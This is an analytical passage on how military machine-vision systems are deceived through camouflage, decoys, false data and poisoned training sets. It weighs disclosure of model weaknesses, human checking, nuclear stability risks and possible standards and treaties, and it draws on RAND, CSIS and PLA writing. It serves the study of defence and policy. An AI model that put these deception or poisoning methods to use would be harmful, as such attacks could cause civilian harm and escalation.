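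Three senior officials have to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms or the expected countermeasures have changed so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Retraining a model to recognise one new paint scheme would probably not require new approval. After many such small updates, though, the model may differ greatly from the one the officials approved.

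Two limits of the directive matter for machine vision. It covers only weapons, which appears to leave out intelligence-centre software that only proposes targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole chain from detection to strike as a weapon system, which would bring such software in. The directive also exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior approval, though not from its design and testing rules. These weapons include drones that complete an attack on an object their operator selected.

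It also sets no minimum score for resistance to deception. It uses words such as "sufficient" and "appropriate", which let the officials who run and approve each programme decide how much resistance is enough. A single number would be a poor rule for weapons as different as a harbour gun and a strike drone, but without one an outsider can't tell whether a weapon complied.

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year. The memorandum also calls for AI that keeps working outside its intended conditions, and for assurance that no company or adversary can substantially modify a system without the government's knowledge and approval. The update was due by 3 September, but no new version appears to have been published by December.

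KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey in which the audit agency GAO questioned officials from 10 of more than 300 Pentagon AI projects, including some that identify targets automatically. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after fielding, although the directive requires monitoring of weapons to detect when new conditions call for more testing. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the published answers do not show whether deception was among the risks. If it was, a team's written record of the risk could later be evidence that the force knew about it.

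## Strategic consequences of attack and defence

A trick that hides one truck from machine vision once has little effect on a war. It matters strategically when an army can repeat it, or when an opponent believes the army can. Nobody appears to have published results from a campaign in which deceiving machine vision made a measurable difference, so the debate rests mainly on theory, workshops and scenarios.

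### Hiding against finding

American planners have long expected better sensors to favour the side that searches. Around 2000 Admiral Bill Owens predicted that US commanders would soon see everything of military significance in a combat zone. Two decades later this had not happened, and *Military Deception* (2019), by Edward Geist and Marjory Blumenthal in War on the Rocks, argued that AI might help hiders at least as much as finders. The side that deceives knows the truth and can assume its opponent is looking for signs of it. Armies have seldom made full use of this advantage because they improvised their deceptions and commanders hesitated to commit troops and equipment to plans with uncertain results.

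Geist and Blumenthal expected software to make deception systematic, and called such software "fog of war machines". *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026), a RAND report with Geist among its seven authors, took up the idea. As ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes the idea, a program would direct decoys, time troop movements to gaps in satellite coverage, generate false radio traffic and sometimes reveal real forces on purpose. According to the report's key findings, which Homeland Security Newswire reproduces, hiders can remain competitive, but only if they invest in new kinds of deception.

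ScienceBlog argues that this should work because combining data from many sensors is "NP-hard", which means that no known method solves every large case exactly in a reasonable time. That is weaker support than it seems, because it concerns exact answers to the worst cases, and airlines, for example, produce good timetables even though scheduling is also NP-hard.

The report argues more convincingly that no computer can analyse information it does not have. Suppose an area contains 20 launchers and 180 decoys. If no sensor registers a difference between them, the best estimate is that each object has a 10% chance of being a launcher, and a faster computer cannot improve on that. If the finder adds a sensor that recognises every launcher and exposes 95% of the decoys, 29 objects remain, 9 of them decoys, and the estimate for each rises to 69%. The contest then depends mostly on whether such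 a sensor exists and whether the hider can afford decoys good enough to fool it too.

Repeated observation helps the finder, because daily images may expose a decoy that never moves and that no crew visits. In War on the Rocks, Geist and Blumenthal suggest that hiders could counter software that learns such differences by adding flaws typical of fakes to their genuine radio traffic, so that the opponent has no reliable examples of genuine traffic. An army would apply the same principle if it marked its decoys and later painted the same mark on a real launcher.

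The war in Ukraine offers some support for each side of the argument. Maurin writes that sensors are now so common there that concealment alone no longer protects movement. But he also describes successfully deceiving Russian soldiers near Pokrovsk in January 2025, when he pretended over the radio to be in a trench whose ownership was in doubt. Two minutes later a Ukrainian drone filmed two Russian soldiers leaving a bunker to check, which showed who held the trench. The call fooled people listening to a radio, not a detector, and Maurin has a commercial interest in deception because he sells decoys. Still, it shows that a deception can yield useful information even if it hides nothing.

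### What each side pays

Another part of the RAND report, on quantity against quality, helps to estimate the value of decoys. It uses Lanchester's square law, a First World War-era formula for battles in which each side can fire at all of the other. A side's strength is its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers. In ScienceBlog's example, 300 jets, each nine times as effective as a cheap drone, face 950 drones. The jets' strength is 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the drones' is 950² = 902,500, so the drones win. Just over 900 drones would be enough.

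Now suppose every drone flies with a decoy that the jets' software can't tell from a real drone. Half the jets' shots go to decoys, which halves their effectiveness to 4.5, and about 636 drones are enough. The drone side saves 264 drones but has to buy 636 decoys, which is worthwhile if a decoy costs less than 264 ÷ 636, or about 41%, of the price of a drone. If the jets' detectors learn to ignore decoys, the saving disappears.

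Paint is so cheap that an army can reasonably use it without knowing whether it works. If painting a truck costs $500 and the truck and its cargo are worth $50,000, the paint pays for itself if it lowers the chance of losing them by one percentage point. A commander could not measure so small an effect in a war. Stripes on many Russian trucks would therefore not show that paint defeats drones. Ordinary concealment may be even better value, as Zhang and colleagues argued for RAND in 2022.

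Retraining a model costs the finder about the same whether the new version goes to 100 drones or 100,000, so the cost per drone is low in a large fleet. However, retraining helps mainly against paint that the developers have already seen. An extra sensor also helps against unfamiliar paint, but the army must buy one for every drone. If a thermal camera adds $1,000 to a $5,000 drone, the same budget buys 17% fewer drones, so the camera is worthwhile only if it raises each drone's chance of success by more than a fifth.

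The European Leadership Network's *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems* finds that cyberattackers often need less expertise and money than the people who design and train an AI system, and that making a system more resilient often lowers its performance. For decoys, Maurin proposes measuring whether the opponent spends more on engaging a decoy than the decoy cost, and whether the deception gives its user freedom of action. The second is harder to measure but may matter more, because a comparison of costs leaves out benefits such as a convoy crossing a road while drones chase decoys.

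### Chinese writing on defeating AI

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) trains its troops to deceive machines. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) describes a programme of "counter-AI warfare" in which troops learn to alter how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors, feed false data to an opponent's systems and overload its computers with noise. Training against three kinds of sensor makes sense against an opponent who combines them. PLA staff also practise noticing when their own machines are wrong. This is an American account of Chinese practice, and it gives no results from the training.

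The PLA's own newspaper discussed Maven in an October 2026 article on 中国军网, *美军以Maven系统推动智能转型* (roughly, "The US military uses the Maven system to drive its intelligent transformation"). In it, Zhang Xiaojun and Li Lin treat Maven as a real success. They write that it grew from an image-recognition tool into a standing part of American command and cut the time from detection to strike in Iran to minutes.

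They then list its weaknesses. Its accuracy drops markedly under strong jamming, among buildings, and against camouflage and deception. It stores secret data in one place, which is a security risk. It may produce more information than a commander can absorb, slowing decisions instead of speeding them up. Allied countries' data laws make it harder to share intelligence across borders.

Singer and Graham describe methods that match most of these weaknesses, such as disguise to fool the cameras or noise to distract the commander. But Zhang and Li do not propose any attack, and their evidence is thin. They mention tests without naming them, give no accuracy figures and rely partly on foreign press reports. They also say Maven distinguished finely between civilian and military targets in a city during the US operation in Venezuela, but do not explain how this fits with their claim that urban cover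 makes it less accurate.

Chinese and American advice is similar. The RAND report recommends new American tools for deceiving an opponent's AI-enabled sensors. New America, the think tank where Singer works, nevertheless suggests that a cultural predisposition to deception helps authoritarian states, and thinks it almost certain that Russia shares its lessons with China, Iran and North Korea. The sharing is plausible, but New America only infers it from these countries' cooperation on much else. The cultural claim is less convincing, because democracies have used deception too. The Belfer Center recalls that in 1944 the Allies used inflatable tanks to persuade German reconnaissance that the invasion would come at Calais.

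### Repair, disclose or keep a weakness

An army that finds a weakness in a detector can repair its own model, tell others so that they can repair theirs, or keep the weakness for use against an opponent. No armed force appears to have published rules for making this choice.

In *First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning*, Waltzman and Szayna (2019) want to extend computer security's long tradition of disclosure to trained models. After the Morris Worm damaged the early internet in November 1988, Carnegie Mellon University set up a team to coordinate responses to such incidents. A second worm a year later showed that the teams created since the first did not cooperate well, and in 1990 they formed an international forum, which had more than 400 members by 2019. Waltzman and Szayna propose that these teams also accept confidential reports of weaknesses in models, including inputs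 that deceive them.

Security teams traditionally define a breach as unauthorised access. Painting a truck to fool a camera involves no such access, so a reporting rule based on that definition would miss the attack.

Repairing a model is also less certain to work than repairing software. A programmer can usually correct a faulty line of code, but the Belfer Center argues that models have these weaknesses because of the way they learn. The Cipher Brief's *Counter AI may be the most important AI battlefront* quotes NIST researchers who wrote in 2024 that available defences lack robust assurances. Publishing a weakness could therefore help attackers immediately while only partly helping owners, which is a good reason to tell owners confidentially first and publish once retraining has been shown to help.

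Using a weakness in an opponent's vision model tends to reveal it. A pattern that hides a truck from the software still appears in the opponent's footage. Once an analyst notices a truck that the software missed, the opponent can search stored film for others and train a new model on them. If each use carried a 2% chance of discovery, the chance that the weakness was still secret would be about half after 34 uses (0.98³⁴) and 13% after 100. An army might therefore save it for one important operation. Waiting is also risky, because the opponent may retrain its model for some other reason and remove the weakness by accident. The army would probably not find out until it tried to use the weakness.

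Keeping a weakness secret is more dangerous when both sides have fine-tuned the same public model, because an army that does not repair its own model is exposed too. If the opponent has a 5% chance each month of finding the weakness independently, it has a 46% chance of finding it within a year.

An army can quietly repair its own model and keep the weakness for use against opponents, but this strategy has flaws. The repair may be incomplete. Allies and civilian users of the same model remain exposed unless the army tells them, and every organisation it tells may leak the secret. An opponent who captures a repaired drone could also compare its outputs with those of the public model, and the differences might reveal what the army had repaired.

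Poisoned data can also spread beyond its target. Emelia Probasco warns in a Lawfare article, which Homeland Security News Wire reproduced, that military systems increasingly mix secret data with commercial and open sources. Someone who corrupts that data to fool a targeting system may also cause economic losses, civilian harm and perhaps unintended escalation.

### Doubt about one's own detector

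An army that knows its detectors can be fooled might adopt them more slowly, have people check them more carefully, or carry on as before.

Adoption shows little sign of slowing in the United States. Maven gained tens of thousands of users and a permanent place in the budget after journalists had reported its low accuracy in unfamiliar terrain. One explanation is that an officer who suspects a detector will fail has no figure to cite when pressed for speed. In CSIS's June 2025 report *Artificial Intelligence and War*, Carol Kuntz finds that the Pentagon lacks tools to predict how accurate and robust its algorithms will be, and warns of tragedy if it uses AI in war without recognising the technology's typical errors.

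Software that many units rely on is also difficult to withdraw. According to NDTV's *How Anthropic's Claude AI Helped US Bomb Iran*, an opinion piece, Central Command used Claude during the strikes on Iran hours after President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using it, because removing it from the Pentagon's systems would take months. That order arose from a dispute with the supplier, not from doubts about accuracy. A closer example is Lavender, an Israeli database that used surveillance data, not images, to score people in Gaza from 1 to 100 and marked those above a threshold as military targets. The magazine +972 reported that it was used despite a known error rate of 10%. Mariarosaria Taddeo, a professor at Oxford, estimates that about 3,600 people were targeted by mistake.

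Closer human checks take time. In the earlier search, which returned 145 possible launchers, an analyst who spends one minute on each finishes in about two and a half hours. If fear of decoys raises that to ten minutes each, the job takes about 24 hours. An opponent can cause this delay even if none of its decoys fools anyone for long. Mackiewicz (2026) writes in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* that stress, uncertainty and pressure from the organisation make human decisions less reliable, especially when time is short. Since armies buy the software for speed, commanders have a strong incentive to shorten the check. *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats human control of fighting at machine speed as the basic unsolved question.

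Waltzman and Szayna suggest that operators should always be able to see what the system is doing and should have to interact with it regularly, so that they do not become complacent. They begin with a story about a tank brigade whose vision system mistakes grenade flashes for cannon fire, and the crews shoot at their own side as a result. The story is based on a real event in which the tanks had no such software. People make this mistake too, so doubt about a detector is a reason to use it less only if the people who would replace it do better.

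Judging by the American evidence, doubt about the software has had little effect on whether the armed forces buy and use it. Its effect on individual analysts is unknown, because nobody has published how often they reject a detection or whether they do so more often after a deception.

### Hidden launchers and false targets in a crisis

Nuclear-armed states try to deter attack with second-strike forces, weapons that would survive a first attack and could be used to retaliate. Some are truck-mounted missiles that rely on moving and hiding to survive. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2025) warns that autonomous systems able to find and strike such weapons could undermine strategic stability even if no AI controls a nuclear weapon.

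The table gives a simple calculation of how good a detector would have to be. It assumes 50 launchers, an equal and independent chance of finding each one, and an attack that destroys every launcher found.

| Share of launchers found | Launchers expected to survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 99.8% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 98% | 1 | 36% |
| 90% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 60% | 20 | practically zero |

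Maven found about 60% of objects in the tests published in 2024, so a leader would rely on a detector of that kind for a disarming strike only if they misunderstood its accuracy. If staff report a 98% detection rate based on tests, but camouflage and decoys have lowered the true rate to 70%, a leader facing 50 launchers will expect one to survive when 15 will. The staff may have no warning of the error, because launchers they have never detected do not appear in their counts.

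In a paper on AI and nuclear risk, RAND (2018) argues that perceived capabilities affect deterrence whether or not they exist. A state that wrongly thinks its launchers are visible might feel pressure to use them before it loses them. A state with good camouflage can strengthen deterrence by demonstrating it, but this helps an opponent retrain its vision models. If the state keeps the camouflage secret, the opponent may be overconfident enough to attack.

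A system can also report targets that are not there. On 9 November 1979 American air-defence aircraft took off after a recorded exercise was mistaken for a missile attack. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* recounts that built-in checks exposed the error in less than six minutes, and that none of the aircraft carried nuclear weapons. The article says AI could make such an error harder to catch. One program could summarise an invented event, a second put the summary into a briefing and a third cite the briefing, so that an officer sees three reports that agree. A decoy that fools a detector could be repeated in the same way on a map and in a language model's summary. SIPRI adds that recommendations can bias decision-makers towards acting when their basis cannot be examined.

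RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (September 2026), funded by the British Foreign Office, uses five scenarios to study attacks on military AI. RAND found that armies will struggle to tell an ordinary malfunction from a deliberate attack, and to establish who was responsible. For example, if a detector suddenly misses most vehicles in its first snowfall, a commander in a tense week could take the failure for the start of an attack. RAND also warns that some command systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so an attack meant to blind one could hit the other. It suggests that attacks on military AI may favour the offence, and that even the appearance of vulnerability weakens the credibility of British defence.

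The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, written in partnership with NATO's chief scientist, reaches less alarming conclusions. It argues that AI brings no fundamentally new kind of vulnerability, and that using AI in an attack does not by itself raise or lower the nuclear threshold. Participants in its workshop thought that the choice of target, the damage and the casualties mattered more. The study also concludes that military AI does not make a state more likely to use a nuclear weapon's electromagnetic pulse to disable an opponent's AI. But it agrees with RAND that speed and opacity leave more room for misperception. Both studies depend on imagined cases and participants' judgement.

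AI could also make a crisis safer. RAND researchers quoted by ScienceBlog about their 2018 paper think that better analysis of an opponent's movements could prevent misunderstandings, and that AI might eventually make fewer errors than people do. These benefits depend on protecting the analysis from deception, and many of the experts RAND consulted feared that an opponent could subvert even a very capable system.

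### Standards, limits and agreements

The Belfer Center's 2019 paper proposes "AI Security Compliance", modelled on the rules that companies must follow to handle card payments. Suppliers would assess the risk of attack before deployment, make their systems harder to break into and plan how to respond to attacks. Governments would require this of their own systems and of anyone who sold AI to them. Armed forces are large customers, so they could enforce such a rule without a new treaty. But a supplier could follow all the steps and still sell a detector that is easy to fool with a pattern nobody has tried.

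Kuntz would start with measurement. She traces errors to flaws in the training data, the algorithm and users' interpretation of its results. A standard that covered only the model would miss errors of interpretation. Eurasia Review proposes a test that includes users, by planting a false report in an exercise and checking whether it is still labelled as fiction when it reaches a commander. NATO's revised AI strategy likewise calls for traceability.

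RAND's 2026 study recommends that governments share information about attacks with allies, review serious incidents afterwards and keep fallback systems. It also recommends clear red lines and communication channels with opponents. Channels seem more useful than red lines when a detector fails in a crisis, because the other side can use them to deny an attack, although this helps only as far as the denial is believed. Red lines also have a drawback, because a state that declares a sensor off limits shows its opponents which sensor it most depends on.

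Treaties that limit what detectors may do would be very hard to verify. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) compares them with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet SS-20, which the treaty banned, had the same first stage as the SS-25, which it allowed, and inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. A model's weights give no comparable outward sign of how it will behave. Inspectors might ask to examine the weights, but few armies would agree, because that would give an opponent the full access needed for a white-box attack.

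Promises about conduct require less inspection. In November 2024 the leaders of the United States and China agreed that humans, not AI, should make decisions about using nuclear weapons, according to RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025). The agreement does not cover the software those humans use to locate missiles. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023), a study sponsored by the US State Department, proposed confidence-building measures for AI in nuclear command. States could add a promise not to deceive or disable the sensors that warn of a nuclear attack. This promise would be easiest to keep for sensors used only for this warning, and hardest for those that also guide conventional strikes.
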